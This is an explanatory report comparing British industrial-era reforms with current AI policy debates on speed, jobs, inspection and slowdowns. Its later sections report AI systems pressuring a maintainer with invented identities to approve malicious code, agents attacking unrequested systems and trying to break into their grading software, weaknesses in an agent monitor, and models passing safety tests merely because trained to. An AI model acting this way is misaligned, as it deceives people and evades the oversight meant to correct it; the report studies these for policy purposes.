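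The interventions also depended on one another, so treating them separately is misleading. The Swing riots helped reformers win the election of 1831. The reformed Parliament then passed the Factory Act of 1833 and the New Poor Law of 1834, so the labourers who broke threshing machines may have helped bring in both the factory inspector and the workhouse. Any assessment of what the machine-breakers achieved depends on how much of each is credited to them.

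This makes the verdict on each intervention less certain, but it strengthens the case for measures that many later reforms could use. National registration of births and deaths helped both the factory inspectors and Snow, and its founders didn't have to foresee either use.

### Cluelessness

A more radical objection is that nobody knows whether even the sewers did good overall. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people can foresee only a tiny part of what their actions cause. A child saved by clean water in 1870 might have hundreds of descendants by now, and one of them could have been a tyrant or a great doctor.

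We can't assume that such effects fade. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of helping an old woman across a road. This slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the help, and the effects spread with each generation.

The unseen effects don't neatly cancel out either. Suppose a rescue does one unit of visible good and has 100 unseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. On average, the unseen effects will add up to about eight units of net good or net harm, so the rescue has only a 54% chance of doing more good than harm. With 10,000 unseen effects, the chance is 50.4%.

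The usual reply is that we should judge an action by its expected value. For every story in which saving the child leads to a tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which letting the child die does. The unseen effects therefore have an expected value of zero, and the rescue is still worth one unit. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* similarly argues that invisible high stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

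This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much less if you list every colour. Greaves concludes that we should limit the principle rather than abandon it, since even medical trials rely on something like it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that we need it to reason about what to do.

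Greaves thinks the problem is harder when there are real reasons on both sides. She discusses a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and outside help might make governments less likely to provide health care themselves. People have serious arguments about whether these effects are good or bad, so it would be wrong to assume they cancel out. Victorian waterworks similarly left Britain with more people, which meant more workers and inventors, but also more soldiers for the empire and more coal smoke.

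Suppose a waterworks does one unit of visible good, and its other effects over two centuries are worth either plus ten or minus ten. If the chance of the good outcome is 60%, the expected value of building it is 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. If the chance is 40%, the expected value is 1 + 4 − 6 = −1. Greaves considers what to do when the evidence doesn't favour either figure. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless another beats it on every reasonable set of probabilities, so the town may build or not build. Under a strict rule, an option is unacceptable if another beats it on any reasonable set, so both building and not building are unacceptable. She is tentative about this, and allows that people may have to settle on their own probabilities and act on them.

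Philosophers still disagree about how far the problem reaches. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between the easy and the hard cases fails, which would make the problem worse. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more hopeful, and uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to turn out better even if we can't trace the results of any single act. That would make it reasonable to learn from past reforms. But the tendency is much easier to check over thirty years, when historians can compare many towns, than over two hundred, when they have only one world to observe.

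Cluelessness therefore supports Garfinkel's doubts about shaping the distant future but only slightly weakens the evidence about people alive at the time. It also limits what "robustly beneficial" can mean. If an intervention had to turn out well in every plausible chain of events over two centuries, no waterworks would qualify, because some of those chains end badly. People can apply the standard only over a period for which they have some evidence about the effects. For a town council deciding on a sewer in 1870, that period was probably a few decades, long enough to cover the childhoods of the next generation.

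## Whether lessons from industrialisation apply to AI

A town council that built a sewer in 1870 could expect the town to need it for decades. Machines also spread slowly enough for Parliament to pass a weak law, see it fail and pass a better one. Researchers disagree about whether governments will have that much time to correct their mistakes with AI.

### Three views of the transition

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Someone has to turn a new AI capability into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change to fit it. Each step can only happen so fast, and better AI does not remove most of these limits. Their sequel, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air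 traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on how people use AI and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial world and prepared for it, but that it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". The British record mostly supports this. Owen saw in 1815 what factories were doing to families, but nobody in his day could have foreseen industrial chicken farming. Still, imagining an industrial world was harder than Narayanan and Kapoor imply, since Smith and Ricardo did not expect one at all.

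In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that drastic early measures could backfire. They call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that attempts to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it will also fail, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that had relied on such controls would then be unprepared to defend itself. Textile machinery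 likewise left Britain despite a ban on exporting it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most AI research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year. This is because each year companies can run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same chips, and they have about two and a half times as many chips.

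Suppose people and AI each contribute 100 units of research effort in one year. A year later, people contribute 104 and AI 2,500, so total effort has grown thirteenfold. Discoveries would grow more slowly than effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first and cannot rush every experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development would speed up less than mathematics. They also assume that current trends last until AI matches human researchers. But progress could speed up by far less than thirteenfold and still be much faster than anything in industrial Britain.

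To show what such rapid change would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only 100 minutes a day. They conclude that institutions, which usually learn by trial and error over many years, would learn too slowly.

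*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with earlier technologies but draws a gloomier conclusion. It argues that farming worsened health for about ten thousand years, and industry caused harm for about a century, before later generations gained. Technologies that change production tend to help powerful people first. Vaccines and sanitation are exceptions because they help people directly.

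The post overstates its case about industrialisation. It claims that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but textile mills employed only about 600,000 people in 1850, or roughly 2% of the UK population. On most estimates, average real wages rose slowly instead of falling. The post's list of other harmful transitions came from ChatGPT, in answer to what its author admits was a leading question. Its main point still holds, because later growth did nothing for a ruined weaver or for a child who died in a Liverpool slum. AI could likewise be a normal technology and still be very bad for many people now alive.

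### Speed

The most detailed evidence on the speed of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

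METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Measurement is also becoming harder, as METR found in its tests of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

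If the pace of progress really has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that better software and more computing power each supply half of normal progress. If computing power grows as before, software progress must triple for total progress to double, because ½ + (3 × ½) = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. But this estimate depends heavily on METR's figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps imply that software progress is 1.8 times as fast, which takes about three times as much labour.

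METR's report changed some forecasts sharply. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which AI has a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will be able to build AI in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

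These forecasts deserve attention but not much confidence. Less than three months earlier, under the group's most aggressive model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Such a large surprise is a good reason to change one's mind, but also a reason to doubt the model. The new forecasts depend mainly on METR's report, so they don't independently support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the acceleration and thinks that people who were had misjudged the earlier evidence.

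The wider economy has changed much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP. Most of the equipment is imported, so he estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures exclude any gains from using AI, which Furman thinks have begun, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption was growing fast but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They expect most of the transition still to come.

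Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, cites survey evidence that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Small productivity gains four years after the launch of ChatGPT are weak evidence about how fast AI will eventually change the economy. Four years after Watt patented his steam engine, he had not yet installed one for a paying customer, and steam's main productivity gains came only after 1830. AI companies, however, can use AI in their own research before anyone else adopts it. So those who expect fast change and those who expect slow change could both be right for a while, with very fast research inside a few companies and slow change almost everywhere else.

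The next table shows how quickly lawmakers would have to act on AI to be no later, relative to the technology, than British lawmakers were during industrialisation.

| Interval in Britain | Actual length | If technology moved twice as fast | If it moved ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's patent to steam's main gains | 61 years | 30 years | 6 years |
| Fever in a cotton mill to paid inspectors | 49 years | 25 years | 5 years |
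| First cholera epidemic to heavy spending on sewers | 39 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| Ten-hour law to the closing of its main loophole | 3 years | 18 months | 4 months |

If the AI transition moved twice as fast as industrialisation, a competent government could still learn as it went, but at ten times the speed it would have to notice a loophole, agree on a remedy and pass a law within four months. The faster the transition, the less reformers can rely on starting with a weak law and improving it, and the more valuable it is to collect information beforehand. John Snow could trace cholera during an epidemic because registrars had already been recording deaths for 17 years, and he could not have set up such a system once the epidemic had begun.

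### Workers' bargaining power

Industrial machines replaced particular skills, but their owners still needed people to operate them, dig coal and build railways. That gave strikes some force, and it helps explain why wages eventually rose. A worker's pay cannot stay for long above the cost of having a machine do the same job. The power loom held down pay in weaving, but AI that could do most kinds of work would hold it down in most trades at once, and displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. Horses may be a better comparison than weavers, because steam power increased the demand for horses for decades, until engines could do nearly all their work.

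Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling and supervising AI, so employers would still need people. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* predicts that AI will take over tasks within jobs and leave people the work that needs judgement and trust. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to do all white-collar work, these jobs may not last. So far there is no sign of a general collapse in employment. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

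If most labour loses its value, the political economists' assurance that displaced workers will find other work becomes much weaker. So does the hope that rulers will make concessions out of fear. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives up power because the poor might revolt, but an elite with AI to run its offices and police its streets would have less reason to fear a revolt. MacAskill and Moorhouse count autocracy sustained by AI among the main dangers.

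One lesson from the same model applies more strongly to AI than to industrialisation: people should secure lasting rights while they still have something to bargain with, because payments that depend on the goodwill of the powerful can stop once the powerful are no longer in danger. Most workers in rich countries can already vote, which puts them in a far better position than the weavers of 1812. Ownership would be harder to secure. Rochdale's founders could open a shop with savings of a few pence a week, but Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Any broad share in AI's profits would probably have to come through taxes or public investment.

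### Human control

A power loom could injure a worker, but it could not resist being switched off. Factory law relied on this. An inspector could fine the owner, and the owner could stop the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without giving it the right goals, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it deeply wrong to think that control needs no technical breakthroughs. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align an automated researcher (make it act as people intend), and that it could then be used to build still more powerful systems.

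The evidence on the models that existed in the summer of 2026 is fairly reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by its July models was low, though it said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But Bot Mutiny reports that in a British government test, one of Anthropic's models invented identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, although the testers found no evidence of real-world harm. METR and another research group also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems. These findings make "not particularly hard" look too confident, though they don't show that people have lost control of AI.

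If owners cannot reliably control their AI systems, fines and lawsuits become less useful and independent inspection becomes more important. The factory inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter mills, whereas METR could study Anthropic only with the company's permission, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. Simple rules also become more useful, because inspectors can check them even when the people or systems under inspection try to evade them. After 1850, for example, an inspector could catch an illegal shift by looking at a clock.

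### Reversing mistakes

Parliament could repeal a bad law and the Lambeth Company could move its water intake, but nobody could bring back the dead or take the coal smoke out of the air. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring many more irreversible decisions in quick succession, such as who controls new weapons and what rights digital minds should have. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* calls these decisions "one-way doors". For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get them back once people have copied them.

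The risk of misuse weakens the case for waiting, even if AI spreads slowly through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise. They rely instead on better defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

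They also worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent. The concern is fair, but some restrictions do end. The United States rolled back its controls on encryption, and Parliament set the Frame Breaking Act to expire in less than two years. How easily a government can undo a restriction depends partly on whether the law includes an end date.

Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct matters more for AI than it did for sewers, and it applies to companies releasing models as well as to governments restricting them. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power after very capable AI arrives, are feasible only beforehand. A country or company that has already won has little reason to share. In such cases, waiting for better information would remove the option.

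### What to watch for

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is about how slowly AI's capabilities change the world, so another record score on a test of those capabilities would not settle the argument. The table lists more useful evidence, some of it adapted from tests in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*.

| Subject | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|
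| AI research | Companies still need human researchers for the main decisions in 2029 | AI does nearly all the research and progress keeps accelerating |
| Productivity | Growth stays within its historical range | Growth rises far above that range, year after year |
| Jobs | Displaced workers find comparable work | Pay and employment fall in many occupations at once |
| Control | Ordinary security measures catch most failures early | Harm grows faster than oversight improves |
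| Correction | Governments fix bad rules before they do much damage | Permanent decisions arrive before anyone can review the last ones |

The row on research should be the first that can be checked against events. The methods Lifland and colleagues use give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of the automated researcher they describe. If companies still depend on human researchers in 2029, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, those forecasts will have been wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse could still be right about a later date.

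Productivity will take longer to judge. Output per hour that grows by 2% a year increases about sevenfold in a century. The same increase in a decade would require growth of about 22% a year. In Britain, output per hour grew by about 0.6% a year between 1780 and 1840, on Allen's figures. A few years of ordinary growth would not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because new technology could arrive much faster than people put it to use. But ten years of ordinary growth alongside a century's worth of inventions would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption.

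Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction is easier to check. If AI clearly and repeatedly outperformed such teams, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human limitations matter little in most such tasks.

The LessWrong post gives two-to-one odds that, even if the world is in reasonably good shape with superhuman AI in 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a time. That could prove right whether change is fast or slow, so testing it needs different evidence. The most useful would be the pay and health of the people AI displaces, followed for years after they lose their jobs. National averages could hide their losses, as they hid those of the hand-loom weavers.

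If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the first of these signs will be faster research inside a few companies, and the change will show up in productivity statistics much later. A government that waits for the statistics will have less time to respond, but for now it can see the earlier evidence only if the companies agree to share it.

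## Which early AI interventions the record supports

Some governments now require AI companies to share part of that evidence. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models.

### Inspection and disclosure

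The table compares these laws with the first two factory acts that matter most here.

| Law | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory act of 1802 | Shorter hours and lessons for apprentices | Unpaid local visitors |
| Factory act of 1833 | Shorter hours for children, age certificates, school tickets | Four paid inspectors with a right of entry |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | State officials, who rely mostly on what companies and whistleblowers tell them |
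| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State officials, who rely mostly on company reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Outside auditors |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and incident reports from makers of the most powerful models | The European Commission, which can test models and restrict their sale |

California and New York mostly require AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which describes the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither state specifies how safe a model has to be.

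This is stronger than the 1802 Act, because an employee who sees a company break its rules can report it with some legal protection, which apprentices did not have. But officials still depend heavily on the company's own account. Illinois's audits and the Commission's powers are closer to the 1833 Act, which introduced paid inspectors. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois's law is the first in any state to require such audits. That law came ten months after California's, whereas Parliament took 31 years to move from unpaid visitors to paid inspectors.

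The maximum fines differ widely. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 18 hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue, or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's fine may still matter if the bad publicity hurts a company more than the fine itself, as it may have hurt the Welsh mill owner whose name the inspectors printed.

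Enforcing a company's own promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one of the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaints, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that the change gave it necessary flexibility. Even if he is right, no state can fine a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. The factory acts avoided this problem by setting working hours in law.

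Large companies may also try to shape the law, as some large mill owners probably did in 1833. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill at all.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The British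 precedent is discouraging. Sir Robert Peel kept registering his mills under the 1802 Act, but most other owners did not.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what outside reviewers can learn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight steps that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. Part of the argument is that earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to have severe hidden problems. Experience with an early version of a technology is weak evidence about a much more powerful one, yet the committee that dismissed the clothiers' fears in 1806 made a similar argument from the small share of cloth that factories then made.

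Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

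Outside reviewers read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to more than companies choose to publish.

But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which is more informative than the company's public statements but much less informative than a direct inspection. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

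METR's access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Six people for one company is a much higher ratio than four inspectors for 4,000 mills. But Anthropic can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November study of research speed, saying the details might speed up other developers.

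The factory precedent does not apply here, because a child's working hours were not a trade secret. Publishing how a company speeds up its research could speed up everyone's research, which many safety advocates want to avoid. A government inspector with security clearance could see this evidence without publishing it. The public would then have to trust the inspector instead of the company.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on its permission to be a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has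 no power to remove its supervisors.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but even weak reviewers have achieved something. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI, so Anthropic is not the only company willing to admit outside reviewers. By contrast, the unpaid visitors of 1802 rarely reported anything. Giving reviewers a legal right of entry and an income that companies don't control would remedy METR's weakness.

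The best argument against relying on audits is that there is no settled way to tell whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A model can do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Factory inspectors could check shifts against a clock, but AI auditors have no equivalent way to measure this risk. An auditor who certifies a model as safe may therefore create false confidence.

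This objection applies more to certificates than to inspection. Auditors can already check plain facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, how much computing power it used and which incidents it left out. Cotra wants companies to disclose the evidence itself so that other researchers can work out better standards. The factory inspectors similarly reported which clauses of the 1833 Act employers were evading.

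### Safeguards that need no agreed forecast

People who disagree about how fast AI will change the world can still support some of the same precautions.

The record supports incident reporting. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that graded their work. Painter (2026) testified to the U.S. Senate that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. The precedent is death registration, but AI incidents may be easier to hide from a regulator than deaths were from a registrar, because a company may be the only one that knows what happened on its own computers.

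Reporting rules could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company need not report what it hasn't noticed. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment severely. New York's three-day reporting limit is better than California's fifteen-day limit if other companies' systems might have the same fault.

*Security* has a less encouraging precedent in Britain's failed ban on exporting textile machines. An AI model is even easier to move than a machine, because a thief can copy its weights without luring away the engineers who built it. Security can still help without preserving a monopoly forever, because a company that learns its model is dangerous can restrict access only if nobody has already stolen a copy. The main drawback is that secrecy can keep out inspectors as well as thieves, and may leave fewer people in control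 of powerful AI.

*Biological defences* are the closest equivalent to sewers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Cities can test sewage for new diseases, and better ventilation can cut infections indoors. Like sewers, these measures don't depend on a particular forecast about technology, because they would help against an ordinary pandemic as well as an attack planned with or without AI.

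Victorian ratepayers put off building sewers even though cholera and typhoid kept killing their neighbours, and voters today may be less willing to pay for protection against a biological attack that has never happened. A determined attacker might also find a DNA supplier who doesn't check orders. The strongest case is therefore for measures that also reduce ordinary illness, because people will benefit from those every winter.

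*Measuring the effects on workers* is cheap and has a clear precedent. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* shows that hand-loom weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820. National wage averages could not have revealed this. A statistics office today could track the same people's pay and occupations for years, along with how much their employers use AI.

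Tracking AI's effects on workers would be harder than it was for weaving, because AI affects parts of many jobs. An employer may also stop hiring young people without dismissing anyone, so a survey of people who lost their jobs would miss the harm. Long-term tracking raises privacy concerns, though tax authorities already hold most of the pay records. If AI turns out to change work slowly, little will have been lost beyond the effort of collecting extra statistics.

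### Income support and shared ownership

Parliament never compensated the croppers, so there is no direct industrial precedent for paying workers whom machines replace. The nearest evidence comes from the old poor law. Clark and Page found none of the large harms to work and land that economists had blamed on relief. But farmers used relief to keep their wage bills down, and employers might do the same with a payment that goes only to people in low-paid jobs.

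Modern trials give better evidence about how people behave. In one American trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours less a week than the second. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years whether or not they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group, but a change in the rules for other unemployed people makes that result hard to interpret.

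Neither trial supports the fear that most people would stop working, but the trials also don't show what would happen if work disappeared. The participants knew the money would end, and other taxpayers or donors were still earning enough to provide it.

Cost is the strongest objection to paying everyone. Giving $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, or about a tenth of the country's output. Supporting a million displaced workers at the same rate would cost $12 billion. A scheme that pays people when they lose their jobs therefore costs little if AI changes work slowly, and grows automatically if it changes work fast. It should cover every displaced worker, because officials would otherwise have to decide who lost a job to AI and who lost it to a recession, much as magistrates in 1812 would have had to separate the effects of frames from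 those of war.

Such a scheme can still fail if nearly all work loses its value, because it is funded by a tax on wages, and revenue would fall as more people needed support. This is the main argument for shared ownership. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

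A similar fund for AI would have to be much larger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion gave 5% of its shares to a fund for all 340 million Americans. Each person's share would be worth about $147 and, at a 4% return, would pay about $6 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at the same return would take a fund of $8.5 trillion. Voluntary gifts will not raise that much, so the fund would need taxes or public investment in many companies. The Rust brothers' foundation had the same weakness, because it had no power to tax International Harvester.

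According to the MIT summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, workers benefited from industrial machinery when it created new tasks for them and when they had enough bargaining power and political voice to claim a share of the gains. This is a reason not to rely on payments alone. A government could favour tools that help nurses do more over tools that replace them, though officials may be bad at telling the two apart. Protecting workers' right to organise requires less foresight, but it will help less if employers no longer need workers.

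### Slowing down

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months, but the companies carried on. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones might go wrong. He now thinks companies should slow down. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

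He sees the problem as urgent because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because he thinks the agents in the OpenAI incident could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet. He proposes first placing outside reviewers inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of AI progress, and finally reaching an agreement with authoritarian governments.

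The best precedent is the ten-hour law, because AI companies face the same problem that John Stuart Mill described among workers. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, and a less careful competitor may take the lead.

This also explains why a company might call for a slowdown while speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) draws that contrast. A mill owner in 1846 could sincerely support the ten-hour law and run his mill for twelve hours until it passed. But this is also a good reason not to let companies set their own pace. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading company writes the rules, they might protect its lead. Cotra notes that OpenAI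 and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, but nobody can count on such restraint lasting.

A slowdown also needs a rule that inspectors can check. The simplest would limit the computing power a company may use to train one model, since large data centres are hard to hide. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. After three years under a fixed limit, a company could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing power. If improvements made after training add another factor of three each year, the figure rises to 729. The limit would have to keep falling, or inspectors would have to monitor the research itself.

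Competition from other countries is the hardest part of intervening early. Ricardo warned that if Parliament discouraged machines, capital would go abroad. An American slowdown in AI could likewise help China catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly for this reason. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Those aims conflict to some extent, because a country that is behind has less reason to accept a limit on how fast it can catch up. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a limit on research.

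Slowing AI development does harm even if everyone complies. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slowdown that delays such cures will lead to more deaths. A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt if companies keep buying chips while a limit is in force and then use them all at once when it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier might even help, because there would be less computing power to drive it and its fastest years would be less extreme. Anyone who doubts that people can control the first systems would consider this a dangerous bet.

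A law slowing AI development can apply to every company at once, whereas an attack on one data centre helps its owner's competitors, including the least careful. A law can also have an end date, a right of appeal and exceptions for medical research, and people can repeal it if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. Some opponents of AI may conclude that they should break the machines themselves, but setting fire to a data centre allows no appeal and may kill someone.

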